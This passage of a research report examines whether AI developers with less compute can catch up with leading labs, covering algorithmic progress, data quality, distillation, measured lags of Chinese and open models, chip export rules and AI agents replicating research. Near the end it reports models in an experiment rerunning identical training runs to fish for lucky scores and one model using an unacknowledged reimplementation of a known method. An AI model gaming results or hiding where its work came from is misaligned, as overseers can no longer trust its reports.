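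Even so, the results show that a developer with very few chips can benefit from some published methods. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) calls these gains "small peanuts" compared with those from compute-dependent methods, to which Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain.

A follower can use compute-dependent methods without matching the leader's compute. Josephson considers the most important methods in DeepSeek's V3 to be compute-dependent, yet DeepSeek trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek evidently had enough compute to benefit from these methods, but a university laboratory with eight chips would not.

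### The compute needed to find a method

Discovering a method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined how much compute discovery takes. Barnett listed 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and read the paper that introduced each one. Where a paper gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations used in all its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

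The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training because they do the same calculations more efficiently. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides the data structures used to train a model among many chips, needed negligible operations but ran on a cluster with the peak speed of about 50 H100s.

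Barnett then asked how many of the methods could have been developed under strict limits on compute. About half used no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

However, among methods that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Frontier training compute has grown faster, so a typical discovery takes a shrinking share of a leading developer's resources. A developer with a fixed budget has to spend more of it on each discovery, because the amount of compute a dollar buys grows much more slowly. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

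All of these figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests on large models. If a laboratory tries five ideas for each one that works, and each takes the same amount of compute, it uses five times the published amount. Barnett also could not include methods that companies keep secret, which may have needed more compute. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute.

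Recognizing a good method may take more compute than inventing it. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers are just as likely to wrongly reject a compute-dependent method after a small test. For example, a researcher who tested sparse attention only on Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model would have rejected it.

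Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher who thinks this obstacle is smaller than it appears. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both points suggest that a well-funded follower can still find and test good methods, while an academic group may struggle to do so.

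Forethought also argues that the benefit of a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as compute grows, so even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. A leader would therefore find it hard to keep such a method secret from any follower with a large cluster, even without leaks.

Barnett's result implies that followers can contribute new methods, but not that they will benefit from them as much as the leader does. To get the extrapolated 352-fold gain from the Transformer, a developer needed over 300 times as much compute as its inventors had used in all their experiments.

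### How much of the progress is better data

Most measures of algorithmic progress count all gains that don't come from compute, including those from better training data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for much of the total. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic text and exercises targeting the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge presented the claim about data as an impression from experience and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

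In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 operations. They judged the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing prediction errors across different texts would have been misleading.

At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual threefold estimate. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a follower could adopt better data without changing its model, or the reverse.

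The balance may be different for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully filtered text. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites a separate study claiming that filtering stops helping once there is enough compute. Patel and Han point out that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 operations can't measure.

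Public data spreads as easily as a paper, since anyone can download the collections that Patel and Han used. But Patel and Han did not test data that companies pay experts to write, or data that companies generate with their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to the Epoch AI essay. A follower that learns how a leader commissioned such data still has to pay for its own, unless it can train on the outputs of the leader's models. If data is the main source of progress, a lack of money could hold followers back even if they know every method.

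### Laboratories differ in how well they use compute

Another weakness of the 2024 study is that its formula assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines the resulting error. If the laboratories with the most training text also have the best methods, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and understates algorithmic progress.

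Whitfill found signs of a larger error in the other direction. In experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the method fixed, extra text helps much more than the 2024 fit implies. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the benefit from extra text, so underestimating that benefit makes progress look too fast. Whitfill initially estimates that the rate was about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole result, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

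Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating but still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year. One reason is that OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, though both used about the same training compute. Ho calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison. A halving time of six years is hard to reconcile with such cases, although better data and distillation may explain part of the improvement.

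Mertens and colleagues estimated separate effects for each developer, which addresses part of Whitfill's objection. They found that progress shared across the field amounted to a factor of 7.5 between models from around early 2023 and around late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the estimate was already just as high for models released in between, so the progress came in a jump, with no measurable progress afterward, rather than at a steady yearly rate.

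Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. It seems unlikely that Microsoft's methods were 26 times better than DeepSeek's. The measure was a single exam-style benchmark, so some of the difference may reflect training data that resembled the questions. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth.

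These differences mattered less at the frontier, where compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. That range depends partly on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4×10^27 operations, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. A follower with excellent methods can therefore build a very efficient small model, but it is unlikely to lead without a stock of chips comparable to the leader's.

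### Catching up with an old result

Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the best capability a leader can reach with a given amount of compute. Only catch-up progress is easy to observe, because nobody trained a frontier-sized model with 2012 methods.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 600-fold since 2019, according to Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Training the original cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The total reduction is measured, but Byrnes only roughly estimates what contributed to it: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data.

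Estimates of yearly progress vary with what they measure. One in the table, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), measures the fall in the price of using open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes at 10^19 operations | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
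| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, extrapolated to growing compute | 2.1 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of using open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute to match an earlier model | 10 | 2–400 |
| Ho's judgment for Epoch AI | All training, as of 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |

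The range of 2 to 400 is the spread between individual cases, while Ho's range of 2 to 50 is a personal 80 percent interval. Ho's central estimate is higher than the 2024 one partly because it includes later training stages, such as those that produce reasoning models. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data is a likelier explanation than scale-dependent methods.

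Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress, partly because of distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Later models may also have trained more on material that resembles the benchmarks.

The first model to reach a given level of performance may also have been trained unusually inefficiently. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 240-million-fold improvement, but the difference probably reflects how xAI trained Grok 4 more than algorithmic progress.

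Fast catch-up lets a developer with few chips repeat an old result by waiting. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, cites yearly gains of 3- to 60-fold and warns that dangerous models could eventually be trained on clusters too small for governments to monitor.

The same progress does much less to close the gap with a leader that keeps improving. With the other values in the first row of the lag formula unchanged, Ho's range of 2 to 50 gives a total lag of 15 months at the slowest rate and just under 10 at the fastest. Even at the fastest rate, five months of the lag come from having less compute.

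## 2025 and 2026: how far followers trail, and how much they copy from rivals' outputs

By the lag formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by 10 to 15 months. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, followers trailed by less.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For open-weight models, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025 and raised the figure to four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports several narrower results, including that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

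The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluated Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated lags for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released on July 16, 2026.

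| Date | Follower | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models for one consumer graphics card | Frontier performance on benchmarks | 12 or less | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI | 3 | Epoch AI |
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI | 4 | Epoch AI |
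| 2026 | Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Questions about furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |
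| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's figures of three and four months may be too low. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight ECI points behind the leading score. That score has risen by about 14 points a year, so eight points are almost seven months of progress. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

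The leading score also rises in jumps, so the lag depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored that November. Its lag was therefore about five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight months measured from GPT-5.

### Why the measurements disagree

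How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own estimate, quoted by Lawfare, was three to six months.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. Those six were mostly public tests of mathematics and science. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three, which were the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a set of hacking challenges, and PortBench, in which a model translates software into another programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used are also not public. Secrecy may not be the only reason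 the gap was larger on these three. Both models scored 96 percent on one of the mathematics tests, so that test had little room to show a difference.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore be a large difference in practice.

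*How far behind are open models?* instead measures, for each benchmark, how many months after the first closed model an open model passed a given score, such as 50 percent. The lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The private-benchmark figure of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. But the lag on everyday work could be longer than on any benchmark, because developers train their models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

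How far Kimi K3 trails depends mostly on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. By scaling01's count, 58 percent of that index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, both of which are strengths of Kimi K3. On the ECI, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 (90 percent interval 153.9 to 158.2). Comparing that score with those of the nearest American models gives a lag of about five months, and comparing the Chinese and American trend lines gives six.

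Kimi K3's results varied widely by task. The Decoder reported that it ranked first in a comparison of web page design but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent. UK AISI and CAISI, the two government institutes, tested its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The leading American models did so for 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

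All these lags start from the day the leader released its model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations on April 7, 2026, but its own employees had been using a version since February 24. Followers also test their models before release, so only the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's affects the lag. According to scaling01, more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

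The figures in the table all measure past lags. To estimate how long followers will need to reach the leaders' present level, scaling01 converted Anthropic's own scores for Mythos Preview to about 161 on the ECI and extended the Chinese trend line. The line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90 percent interval of about nine to 14 months. This projected lag is longer partly because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

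### Why followers are closer than the formula predicts

With a tenfold gap in compute and methods arriving six months late, the formula gives a lag of 13.8 months if methods improve threefold a year and 11.2 months if they improve tenfold. Only the results from private benchmarks are close to these figures. For each measured lag, the table shows how far a follower's effective compute must have exceeded the amount assumed in the formula.

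| Measured lag in months | Extra factor if methods improve threefold a year | Extra factor if methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

For the seven-month average of Chinese models, the extra factor is about four at either rate.

Followers may learn methods faster than the formula assumes, which could explain part of the difference, though only if methods improve very quickly. If methods improve tenfold a year and a follower learns them immediately, a tenfold shortage of compute causes a lag of only 7.5 months. But a developer needs about three months for a new training run, and that delay would increase the lag to 9.4 months.

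Another possible reason is that followers can devote a larger share of their compute to developing models. Nathan Lambert, who visited several Chinese laboratories, wrote in Interconnects that until recently they had far fewer users to serve than American companies. If the leader uses half its compute for customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the follower uses a fifth, a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 6.25-fold gap in compute for development, which shortens the lag by about two months. This advantage may be disappearing, because demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

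Estimates for individual training runs, however, do not show a much smaller compute gap. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 had about the same ECI score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, and took an eighth as much compute to train. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 almost six months later, with less than a tenth of the compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and two pairs of models are weak evidence. But if they are typical, Chinese developers got better performance for the compute they used, and their training runs were not unusually large for their resources.

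Better methods alone would not explain this. Moonshot reported that changes to Kimi K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is slightly below the threefold yearly improvement that the formula already assumes for every developer, so it would help Moonshot keep pace with the leaders but not catch up with them.

One of Kimi K3's new methods, a form of attention that needs less compute, also came largely from public research. It is related to Gated Delta Networks, which academic researchers helped develop and which appeared in late 2024. About a year and a half later, models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia used related designs. American companies can use such designs too.

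Tuning to benchmarks probably explains some of the difference too, because open models trail by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. If the private results are more accurate, the extra factor is between 1.5 and 3.3 rather than four. Followers may also save compute by leaving out abilities that the main indexes barely measure. Lawfare cites a Chinese blogger's report that DeepSeek V4 handles only text because the company lacked the money and compute to add images and sound.

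### Distillation

Strictly, distillation means training a model to match a stronger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60 percent and another 30 percent, the student model learns that both would fit, which it could not learn from a single written sentence. Outsiders usually see only a closed model's text, and most people now also call training on that text distillation.

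DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, based on figures Anson Ho collected at Epoch AI. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token but has far more in total.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
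| Distilled version | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled version | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled version | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled version | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest version kept most of R1's ability on MATH, a set of school competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, it did only slightly better than chance. Small models can evidently learn a narrow skill from a teacher much more easily than broad scientific knowledge.

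Ho calculated that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA Diamond and by more than a hundred times on MATH. Based on limited evidence, Ho roughly guesses a several-fold reduction across a broad range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are probably distilled from larger ones and may have several times fewer parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall.

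If distillation makes a follower's compute four times as effective, the formula's predicted lag falls from 13.8 months to 7.1, almost exactly the average lag for Chinese models. A mixture of faster learning, better data and benchmark tuning could produce the same result, so the match does not prove that distillation is the cause.

Distillation has limits even when outputs are easy to get. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A student may also do well on the tasks in its training examples but worse on others. A student that only imitates its teacher's answers doesn't get the practice that reinforcement learning provides, so developers who want a model that can reason and act in many settings still have to build suitable tasks and pay for large amounts of trial and error.

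### Accusations and denials

Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks on our models", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar accusations and that the White House followed in April. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander".

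On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had collected billions of tokens from millions of interactions with American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the collection.

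Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that the agencies also claimed distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate the cost of training V3. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered one training run and would not have included the cost of developing any American model whose answers DeepSeek used. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

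The alleged amounts are large enough to matter for the later stages of training. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1. Ho multiplied an alleged 10 million exchanges by a guess of 10,000 tokens each, and estimated that MiniMax alone might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even that would be less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so a follower still has to do its own pre-training or start from someone else's open-weight model.

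The number of tokens also doesn't show how much a model improved. Some researchers look for signs of copying in a model's style, such as words it uses unusually often. Such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's data. AI-written text is now so common on the web that a model can pick up another model's style without anyone intending it.

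Lambert thinks distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability, because the model's quality shows that Moonshot can solve the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. But skilled engineers could also have gained from other companies' outputs, and the model's quality doesn't show how much. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites two anonymous sources who said Zhipu AI had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5. One of them partly blamed American companies' better safeguards against distillation. If so, distillation mattered to at least one leading Chinese developer in late 2026.

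### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho concluded that a developer with little compute probably can't keep up with the leaders. Such a developer could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Ho examined how much more each approach would help the follower than the leader.

A shortage of compute encourages invention. A company that cannot afford the usual method has more reason to try an unproven idea that might save a lot of compute, and it risks less money when the training run is small. But the leaders can test more ideas and pay more for researchers, and they produced most of the biggest advances, including Transformer-based language models and reasoning training. Ho therefore expects companies with more compute to find new methods at least as quickly as their poorer rivals.

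Copying is unlikely to close the gap either. Ho cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. Ho acknowledges that market value is not directly comparable to a model's capability, but the effect seems too small to cancel a tenfold difference. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods.

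Distillation is the only one of the three approaches that clearly favors followers, and Ho doubts that it reduces the compute needed by as much as a factor of ten. Ho does not rule out another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, but reasoning models came from OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

Kimi K3 greatly strengthened the case that followers are catching up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up. The research group Bloomberg Intelligence had already put the performance gap at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to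 *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

Lambert put the lag at three to five months, down from an earlier estimate of six to nine. Moonshot had come close to OpenAI and Anthropic with vastly less capital, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies might even take the lead if they keep spending this efficiently. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Fortune that a chip shortage had led Chinese laboratories to ways of calculating attention that cut its complexity about tenfold. In data from the software company Larridin, Chinese models handled about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

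Cheap models can win many customers without being close to the frontier, since most everyday tasks don't require the best model. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, even though it was eight months behind the best. Lambert suggests that Chinese companies are efficient partly because catching up costs less than finding a new direction. That saving would shrink as they approached the lead.

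The trend lines don't yet show followers catching up on the ECI. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's unofficial score fell exactly on the earlier Chinese trend. scaling01 estimates that Zhipu AI has improved by 16.2 points a year and Moonshot by 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Anthropic's rate drops to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, so a single model can change these slopes substantially. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027.

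Ho's argument is about whether a follower can fully catch up, so it is compatible with a lag of a few months. Ho suspects that the lag has been fairly stable because the compute gap has also been fairly stable. Ho expected the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years and thought it might widen as American companies built larger data centers. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had said it might already be widening.

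### New limits in late 2026

In November 2026, Chinese developers faced a new export rule restricting their use of American chips in foreign data centers, and stronger safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation of their models' outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that Chinese companies had long relied on both the chips and distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) predicted that the measures would slow training and widen the gap with American companies.

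Zhipu AI designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters and had hoped to release it by the end of the year. According to The Business Times, the chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. On November 23, the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a clear case of a better method partly replacing compute, at least until other developers adopt the design.

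Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Its best model would then be at least a year old just before each new release, instead of six months old. Averaged over time, the longer gap would add about three months to Moonshot's lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. The lag for China as a whole would grow by less if other companies released models in between.

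The effect of blocking distillation depends on how much it had helped followers. If it had doubled a follower's effective compute, losing it would eventually add 3.3 months to a seven-month lag, assuming methods improve threefold a year. If it had provided the whole fourfold advantage, the lag would double to about 14 months. The full effect would take time to appear, because followers would keep what their existing models had already learned and could still distill open-weight models.

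Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months. That would be worse than Kimi K3's lag of five or six months on the ECI, but Chinese models have at times been as much as 14 months behind since 2023.

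## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that replicate and run experiments

A follower that can no longer train on a rival's outputs can still rebuild the rival's methods, but this takes skilled engineers, whom small developers struggle to hire. AI agents can now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that carries out a long task using tools such as a programming environment, choosing each step based on the last result. Cheap agents should help methods spread faster. Whether they also bring followers closer to the leaders depends on how much of the work needs chips rather than people, and on who has the best agents.

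### What a replication costs

Rebuilding a published method takes five steps, which the agent repeats until the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

| Step | What the agent does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Works out the method and guesses what the paper leaves out | Labor |
| Write | Turns the method into working code | Labor |
| Run | Trains one model with the method and one without it | Compute |
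| Compare | Checks whether the gain is real and matches the published one | Labor, plus compute for repeat runs |
| Revise | Finds the fault and changes the code | Labor, then another run |

The cost of the third step varies widely. An experiment on a very small model may cost a few dollars. OpenRSI, an open project that builds tests for research agents, lists three realistic model-development tasks that take from 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours each time the agent goes through the steps, or about $15,000 to $52,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour.

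Agents reduce a developer's need for engineers but add to its need for compute, because they also run on chips. For large experiments, they add little.

### Rebuilding a method and rediscovering it

Agents did poorly in the first tests of replication, in 2025. *PaperBench* (2025) asked them to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch and graded the results against detailed requirements that the papers' authors had helped write. The best agent scored 21 percent. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), the standard agents in that test improved little after the first hour. Running every experiment was so slow and expensive that PaperBench also has a cheaper version, which grades the code without running it and so covers only the steps that require labor.

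*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on records from a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality in the shortest time. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also received hints, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-style description. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

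Agents have since become very good at an easier task, repeating a study using its original code and data. *AI R&D Automation* reports that the best score on CORE-Bench, which tests this, rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. Agents can also complete much longer tasks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements showing that GPT-4 in 2023 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 did so on tasks that take about 12 hours.

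So an agent can probably get a developer's published code running with little help. But many leading developers publish no code, and followers have to rebuild the method from a description or rediscover it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could do either with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. For the rediscovery test, they used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

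GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its technique slowed training considerably, so the figure was only 15 percent at equal training time. Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it had learned in training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until their scores improved by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

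Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, using a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

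These later attempts are more relevant to diffusion, because a follower usually has a paper, a new hire or a released model to learn from. Knowing the method evidently helped Astra, but the engineering and testing were still hard. One method is weak evidence, and only the experiment with the paper's text resembled an ordinary replication, because Owen and Bye had asked the other models for something new. A follower may also be satisfied with part of a method's gain.

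In the contest to train GPT-2 quickly, AI systems have also been better at applying ideas than at coming up with them. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had several models search for better optimizers without internet access, and none found a fundamentally new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists four recent improvements that people made with the help of AI systems, and contrasts them with Muon, an optimizer that came from human researchers and cut training time by 21 percent.

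### Good engineering, poor judgment

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and further credit for GPUs. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

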